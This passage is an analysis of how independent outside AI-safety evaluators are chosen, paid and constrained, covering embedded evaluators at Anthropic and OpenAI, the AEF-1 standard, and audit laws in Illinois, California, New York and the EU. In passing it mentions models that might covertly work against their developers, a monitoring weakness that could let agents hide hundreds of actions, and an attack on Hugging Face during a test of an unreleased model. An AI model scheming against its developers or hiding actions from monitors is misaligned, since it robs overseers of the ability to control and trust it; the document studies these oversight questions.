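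In an invented example, a developer will give Heron's outside reviewer another $2 million of work if she describes the six crashed tasks as a minor technical issue. If she does, there is a 10% chance that somebody will expose her, which would cost her $10 million in lost business. Her expected loss is $1 million, so softening the report leaves her $1 million ahead on average, even though exposure would cost her five times what the extra work is worth.

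With random assignment, the developer can't reward her with the next review. She might still hope for some consulting work, worth perhaps $200,000. The table shows what happens when the arrangement changes:

| Arrangement | Work gained by softening | Chance of exposure | Expected gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer chooses the reviewer | $2 million | 10% | Gains $1 million |
| The developer chooses, but others recheck more reports | $2 million | 30% | Loses $1 million |
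| Random assignment | $200,000 | 10% | Loses $800,000 |
| Random assignment, with almost no rechecks | $200,000 | 1% | Gains $100,000 |

The last row shows why Gujarat's decision to leave out the rechecks matters. Random assignment removes most of the reward for softening a report, but even a small reward can be enough to tempt a reviewer who is unlikely to be caught.

The calculation leaves out a reviewer's conscience, which may be worth more to her than $2 million. It also treats an organisation as one person. If the employee who writes the report gets a bonus for keeping the client, and her employer would bear most of the loss, she has more reason to soften it than the table shows. A reputation for honesty can also be valuable. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, even under Gujarat's original system.

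Its most serious omission is unconscious bias. A reviewer who sincerely thinks the crashes are unimportant doesn't believe there is anything to expose, so raising the penalty to $50 million might not change her report. Random assignment may not be enough either. Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned experts to a side, and many still favoured the side they were given. The reviewer also needs to feel that she works for somebody other than the developer, which is a good reason for a central fund to pay her and receive her report first.

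### What is different about AI

An engineer can check a factory audit by returning ten days later and measuring the same smokestack with the same equipment. Some claims about an AI model are almost as easy to check. A second team can rerun Heron's 50 hacking tasks, or read the records to see whether six of the tasks crashed. But if a reviewer concludes that Heron is unlikely to deceive its users over the next year, no instrument can show that she was wrong, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone finds out.

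Judgements like this are the hardest to recheck and, if the forensic findings carry over, the most vulnerable to bias. Having two reviewers judge the same raw evidence separately, with only one of them chosen by the developer, would partly address this. If the developer's reviewer reaches more reassuring conclusions across many models, that is a warning sign of bias, even though nobody knows which reviewer was right about any particular model.

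Another remedy comes from a theory by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite. An inspector's employer secretly changes the thing being inspected, then checks whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, the body that pays the reviewers could train a hidden dangerous ability into a copy of a model and reward reviewers who find it. It would need to do this often, because one bad round wouldn't prove much. A good reviewer who finds 80% of such abilities would still miss at least four out of ten about 12% of the time. A reviewer could also be excellent at finding planted faults but too lenient in judging whether a real one should delay a launch.

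Random assignment also needs enough reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all did much the same work. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and they don't all have the same skills. If eight could test Heron's hacking ability, but three worked for a rival, two had financial ties to the developer and one had no free staff, the draw would be between two. The developer still couldn't pick the more lenient one, but both reviewers would expect to work with the developer again soon, so they would have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

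Reviewers also need time to learn how a model works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might need to last longer than a year when a reviewer must spend a lot of effort getting to know a client. Longer assignments would save money and produce better-informed reports, but they would give the reviewer more time to become attached to the people she is judging.

Not paying the reviewer solves only part of the problem. METR, for example, took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but an unpaid reviewer still depends on the developer for access. Losing access to the next model because of a critical report could matter as much to the reviewer as losing a contract.

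Setting the fee too low can also corrupt a review. The cheapest audits in Gujarat sold for less than it cost to take the measurements they were supposed to report. If a central fund offered $100,000 for tests that cost $300,000 in staff time and computing power, even an honest reviewer would have to leave most of them out, and one who wanted to stay in business might guess the missing results.

Until such a fund exists, a company can copy some of its features. Duflo and colleagues report that a 2008 agreement between the New York attorney general and credit rating agencies required clients to pay for ratings upfront. Heron's company could pay its reviewer in full before she starts, and sign a contract with her for its next three models that bars it from cancelling over a report it dislikes. Its directors' safety committee could list the qualified reviewers and pick one by lot, so that the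 product lead has no say in the choice.

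## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them for weeks or months. An evaluator who can read training records and talk to engineers may notice a problem that nobody would have included in a summary for her. But she also depends on the developer for her laptop, her desk and any invitation to return.

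An outside evaluator's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays her, what she may see and publish, and what happens if she finds something bad. Auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate under a system in which the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own outside evaluators.

### Pledges and negotiations

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

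The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

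Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Anthropic was describing its "current" conversations, so its reply doesn't rule out that it had asked for more control a week earlier. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

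The worry about secrets is reasonable, but a company's most valuable secret may also be the evidence a reader most needs. For example, one technique reportedly makes Astra reveal less of its reasoning. A rival would like to know about it, and so would anyone trying to judge whether OpenAI can still monitor the model.

### Three tiers at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined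 categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details when a question depends on them, after internal approval.

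METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but they get less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

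A trial period is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets. But Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after reading its first full review, which gives SecureBio a reason to make that review favorable. Anthropic could avoid this by promising in advance to promote any evaluator that leaks nothing, whatever its report concludes.

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. It had not yet decided what evaluators could see or how they would report. Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, so a harsh report by Faculty could cost its parent company more than the evaluation work is worth. That fits badly with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists as expertise,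 financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish.

Anthropic compares its system to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose which regulator sends the examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, whether training encouraged this, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

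Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

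A list of approved employees can leave out the people who know about a problem, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose 40 engineers worked on a training run and three of them know that something went wrong. If OpenAI picked eight of the 40 at random for Apollo's list, it would have about a 50% chance of leaving out all three. A manager who wanted a good result might make that more likely, perhaps by choosing the engineers who were best at explaining why the run went well.

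Apollo plans to publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. Under Apollo's rules, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for them simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If Heron's developer had the same rule and an engineer told an evaluator that nobody had rerun the six crashed tasks, the evaluator would have to find the test records or ask the company to confirm it before publishing this. If the company declined, she could report that and explain how it limited her conclusions.

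The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an evaluator should look for records anyway. But some of the most useful things employees report are not recorded anywhere. For example, an engineer might say that her manager discouraged her from rerunning a test. OpenAI would have an obvious reason not to attest to that, and the reader might never learn what the remark was about.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

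Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may hope for another offer.

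| Evaluator | Who chose it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | What follows from a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; AI companies give it free use of their models | Nearly everything the risk teams see, except customer data, legal advice and architecture | Its own findings, with redactions it can dispute | METR can publish it; Anthropic decides what to change |
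| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Material for a narrow review | What Anthropic approves | Anthropic can keep it private |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Not settled when announced | Not settled when announced | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed models, records and employees | Two reports, with limits on evidence and conversations | Apollo can publish the conclusion; OpenAI decides what to change |
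| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models in training | Some lessons from its work | OpenAI's researchers can use it to make repairs |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors; AI companies give it free use of their models | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | Unclear | OpenAI decides what to change |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI's alignment tests | Unclear | OpenAI decides what to change |

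The companies keep the power to stop a training run or a release, so the evaluators' main power is to tell the public what they find. The rules on redaction and approval therefore matter more than they would if a bad finding automatically delayed a launch.

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised, but its terms for SecureBio don't. OpenAI's terms are further from Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

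thezvi was pleased that OpenAI had made the agreements at all, and thought it had picked good partners. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI may yet treat them as a first step towards it.

### METR's money and connections

METR works inside both companies and has published far more about them than the other evaluators, so its interests matter most. METR says that donations fund its work and that it has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, including gifts that those employees direct. The shares that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity therefore can't fund METR, at least while the donors still work at Anthropic.

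METR's *Featured Research* adds that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including the Hugging Face inquiry. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. With that much money, it doesn't need to please OpenAI to cover its costs.

METR uses the companies' models for free, in what it calls "significant" amounts, for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a company ended this free use, METR could probably pay for it. Access to unreleased models and internal records would be much harder to replace, because no donor can buy it.

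METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack and said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

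This was unusually candid, and it's the best evidence that dependence on access affects even an unpaid evaluator. A change of emphasis can matter to a director who reads only two pages. The change may also have been harmless, since a developer can fairly object to an exaggerated sentence. METR could let readers judge by publishing the developer's comments next to its replies, after removing anything confidential.

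The field is also small, and people move between its organizations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Even without a bribe, the prospect of a job can draw an evaluator toward the company's point of view, and given the results of the forensic experiments, it would be unwise to rely on the evaluator's own sense that they were being fair.

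### Disagreeing with Anthropic in public

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how METR behaves when it disagrees with a company it depends on. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 for the March review, so METR could check material the public couldn't. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the report's February version and its revised March version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

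METR did the same in May, after criticising Anthropic's survey of whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It recommended that people read its original review of the report as first received. If METR had published only its later review, Anthropic's corrections would have made the original report look better than it was.

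METR's decision to publish its disagreement is better evidence of independence than a promise in a contract. It could have written only that it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and raised the problems in a private email. But the disagreement did Anthropic little harm, because both thought the model was safe and the review came out about three months after the model's release. METR hasn't yet had to say publicly that Anthropic should withdraw a model that earns billions of dollars.

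METR also objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it by itself. Six months later, METR reported that something like this was happening.

### A doubling that outsiders can't check

METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain.

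When Anthropic employees guessed in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, METR treated the guesses as very weak evidence rather than simply adopting them. METR did find a substantial speed-up, but Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected one.

But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown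 Calls* (2026).

His argument has some force, because a recipe for faster AI research could make the danger METR describes worse. It also suits a company that was about to sell shares and didn't want to help its competitors. A second evaluator with no ties to Anthropic could separate the two motives by reviewing the unredacted evidence and publishing only whether it supported METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were necessary.

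The redactions matter because the result is close to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which applies when AI doubles the rate of progress. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's central estimate from benchmark scores, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But AI was probably already helping before October 2025, and counting that help could push the figure over 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

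Anthropic itself decides where it stands against its policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including that judgment. It's unclear whether METR's report contributed to the stricter training standards that Anthropic adopted in November.

The report is also a poor test of whether an evaluator will publish findings that are unwelcome to its host. It appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors might have welcomed the finding that the company's models were improving twice as fast. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote that the work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised, so the report shows what deep access can produce but not yet how the new terms work.

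### AEF-1, clause by clause

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1, and METR has filled in the standard's checklist for some of its reports. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. In an earlier essay, from November, he described the Forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people who move between the two.

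Section 2.2 of the standard, on control, requires that the system provider, the company whose AI system is being assessed, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Because this wording mentions only the provider, Bak-Coleman points out, it wouldn't stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. He acknowledges that another part of the standard would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but disclosure alone would satisfy that requirement.

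His example is Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls the company, and Anthropic may have sold its stake. If it hasn't, Goodfire might have a reason to be hard on OpenAI, while OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire might give it a reason to be lenient. These opposing interests don't necessarily cancel out. Two American heart associations are stricter about such conflicts when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

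The employment question in section 2.4(5) of the checklist is whether any of the people working on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the provider or a direct competitor. A reviewer who left the provider last month, or will join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

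The checklist's wording supports Bak-Coleman's criticism, as METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. The assessment recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, because the checklist didn't cover job talks. But METR disclosed the talks alongside its report, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. Taking that evaluator off the assessment until the talks ended would have been better still.

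Another of his examples is Tom Cunningham, whom METR credits in a report that assessed OpenAI among others. The report's checklist doesn't mention that he used to work at OpenAI. METR (2025) had publicly announced his arrival and said he was most recently a data scientist there, but someone reading only the risk report and its checklist would have missed the connection. Former employees are among the few people who know where a company's problems are, which is a reason to disclose their history rather than ban them.

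The general rule in section 2.4, on disclosure, is that "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." Bak-Coleman invents a case in which a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, starts an evaluation organisation with money from one of the company's investors, and accepts a job offer from the company while assessing it. He says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

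That may be true of the specific questions, but the general rule is broad enough to cover all of it. A job offer and a sister's shares are plainly potential conflicts of interest. But the evaluator has to recognise them as relevant, and if she believes she is unbiased, she may honestly leave them out. Specific questions are useful because they don't depend on her opinion of herself. The Forum could fix much of this by adding a few questions about jobs and consulting in the past four years, any current job talks, and the interests of close relatives.

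Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR bans gifts from the companies' employees, but that ban alone doesn't exclude investors who have never worked for one. If Anthropic's largest outside shareholders supported an evaluator through their foundations, readers would want to know, even if nobody at the foundations had ever mentioned Anthropic to the evaluator.

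His last point is the hardest to answer. A developer can reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back, and AEF-1 can't prevent this. METR and Redwood's comments on their Hugging Face report suggest he is right to worry. A disclosure form can't remove the pressure, because every embedded evaluator would write the same thing on it. A developer could reduce the pressure by agreeing on access for the next assessment before reading the current one.

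### Why evaluators accept these terms

Evaluators answer their critics by arguing that an outsider who insists on perfect independence may end up seeing nothing. Outsiders need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, at least where the law doesn't require access. METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. Only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, did they receive a more complete set of transcripts, which they would have missed if they had quit over the first set.

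Supporters of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies also argue that testing a finished model comes too late. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. But METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing did not adequately manage the risks, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* calls for outside assessments of training runs. The attack on Hugging Face strengthened this argument, since it happened during a test and involved an unreleased model.

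METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also depended on models the public can't use. It covered three internal models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had previously reported in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because it included these newer models.

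Evaluators have to earn developers' trust to get access like this. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to a few of its own staff. Developers still have some reason to be nervous. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

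This is a good case for starting with imperfect terms, but it can't justify every restriction. Evaluators may have to keep a model's architecture secret to get access. The need for trust seems a weaker reason to let a company choose which employees an evaluator can talk to, since someone who can keep OpenAI's source code secret can presumably also keep a conversation secret. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and have protection from retaliation.

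In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. The November agreement improves on these terms in at least one respect, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

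OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. They could settle the question at low cost with a second visit, as Gujarat's engineers did when they went back to the same smokestacks.

METR has also published reviews of the misalignment and automated research chapters of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Apollo didn't say when its four months at OpenAI would begin, so its results may not appear until 2027. Apollo is free to tell the public if OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, so its reports will be worth reading for any such refusals as well as for the findings.

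## What the law requires of reviewers

Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A law could instead require a developer to accept a reviewer, give the reviewer a right to see the evidence, and specify who chooses and pays the reviewer. As of December 2026, no developer in the United States is legally required to undergo an outside safety audit, though Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028.

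The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 doesn't create such a duty. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dismissed its auditor the next day would not have broken the law.

### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the country that requires outside audits. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Their support may mean that they welcome scrutiny or that they don't expect the audits to cost them much.

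Under the act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Heron's company couldn't offer a bonus for a clean report. But it could refuse to rehire an auditor whose report it disliked, because the act has none of the Gujarat experiment's main safeguards, such as random assignment and rechecks.

The auditor has a right to all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company publishes. The company may stop her from taking notes or copies and may require her to work on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder for a second expert to check her work.

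The auditor's report must cover whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, any important departures from it, and any conflicts of interest among the auditors. She must also assess the company's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them. This assessment may be the most useful part of the report. If Heron's company gave Dana a veto but only two days to use it, the auditor could point this out.

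Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's attorney general can ask for the report, but the company may redact that copy too, so the officials who enforce the law may never see the auditor's most worrying evidence if it is a trade secret.

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If following its framework would delay Heron by a week and cost $20 million, the company would save money by launching on schedule and paying the fine, though the publicity might cost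 it more.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who had sincerely talked himself into an unreasonable conclusion would meet only the good-faith condition, so the rule can cover self-deception as well as lying.

### California's rules for reviewers

California has two new laws about who may review AI systems, both from September 2026, but neither makes a developer hire a reviewer.

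SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the start of 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant is controlled by the companies it assesses or depends on them for its operations or management. The organisation may charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

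Developers of any size can use such an organisation but don't have to. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, called the arrangement voluntary. The law also doesn't require anyone to publish assessment results, but the organisations must report every year on their own methods, governance and funding.

A developer might still volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong incentive to find a lenient certifier. The final version weakens that incentive, but it also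 gives developers less reason to have an audit at all.

Reviewers can depend on a developer for free use of its models as well as for fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for one of its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A small reviewer that needed that much computing power could hardly turn down such credits. SB 813 has detailed terms for payment but doesn't mention free use of a model.

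The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may audit a company's AI controls for compliance with California law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the text, which is more specific about independence than the Illinois act:

- An auditor can't take the work if she has a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair her independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
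- She can't audit a system or process that she helped to build.
- She can't look for a job with the company or discuss one while she is taking part in the audit.
- She can't take part if, in the past 12 months, she worked for the company with significant responsibility for what she would be auditing.

These rules would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if METR's assessment had counted as this kind of audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law doesn't. An auditor who hoped for a job at the company could therefore write her report with that in mind and ask for the job the day after she signed it.

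The auditor must list what she couldn't assess and what evidence she lacked. She gives her report to the company, which this law doesn't require to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove her from the registry after giving her a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards of independence instead. Since California doesn't require AI developers to have a safety audit, the registry may at first make little difference to them.

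### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, report serious incidents, and register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act doesn't require an outside reviewer, so it has no rules about who chooses or pays one. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law omits this ban.

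The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The act requires developers to test these models and reduce the risks, but the terms for outside testing are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

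Developers that sign the code agree to have a model tested by qualified, independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed fully, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable when so few organisations can do the work, but a developer might also find nobody because it offered a low fee or poor access. As in California, an evaluator should reach her conclusions free from the developer's control, although the developer still chooses her.

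Signatories send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, so the public may learn less than in Illinois.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can appoint its own experts to examine a model, and it can demand that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion of turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

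| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who picks the reviewer | What a bad finding can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | The developer | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | A developer that volunteers | Nothing automatic; a court can consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by 2029 | The company under audit | Recommended repairs |
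| New York's RAISE Act | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody has to | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act and its code | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | The developer, though the Commission can appoint experts | A fine, or a demand to withdraw the model |

### Complying with a bad policy

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement, because an auditor might have discovered that nobody had rerun Heron's six crashed tasks, but the developer still writes the policy it has to follow.

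Suppose Heron solves 22 of the 50 hacking tasks and the company raises its limit from 20 to 25. Under the Illinois act, the company would have to publish an important change like this, with a justification, within 30 days. If it did, an auditor could truthfully report that it had followed its framework, even if she thought 25 was far too high. She might criticise the limit elsewhere in her report, but the act doesn't require her to judge whether the model is safe enough.

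Audits may encourage companies to promise less. An auditor can tell whether Heron's developer broke a precise limit, but has nothing definite to check if the framework promises only to keep risks "acceptable". This is another reason for a regulator to set at least some of the limits, or for the auditor to report which promises were too vague to check.

None of the state laws lets an outsider approve or refuse a release. An annual audit also comes too late for many models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor could finish a report on one model after customers had moved to the next. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one.

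Other states and Congress are considering similar rules. DLA Piper reports that Virginia is studying whether to use independent verification organisations. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under it, the federal government would license such organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. Licensing would give the government some control over who may review a model, but the developer would still hire the reviewer.

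### A regulator that can refuse

Some people think only a government agency with the power to refuse a release can remove the conflict of interest. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for rules modelled on those of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models, and a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it didn't meet high safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the essay.

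An official who can't own shares in the developer loses no money if Heron is released late, and she can give full weight to the harm it might do to strangers. She can also hold every company to the same standard, so a developer that waits for approval doesn't fall behind a domestic competitor. Foreign developers could still get ahead, unless their governments had similar rules.

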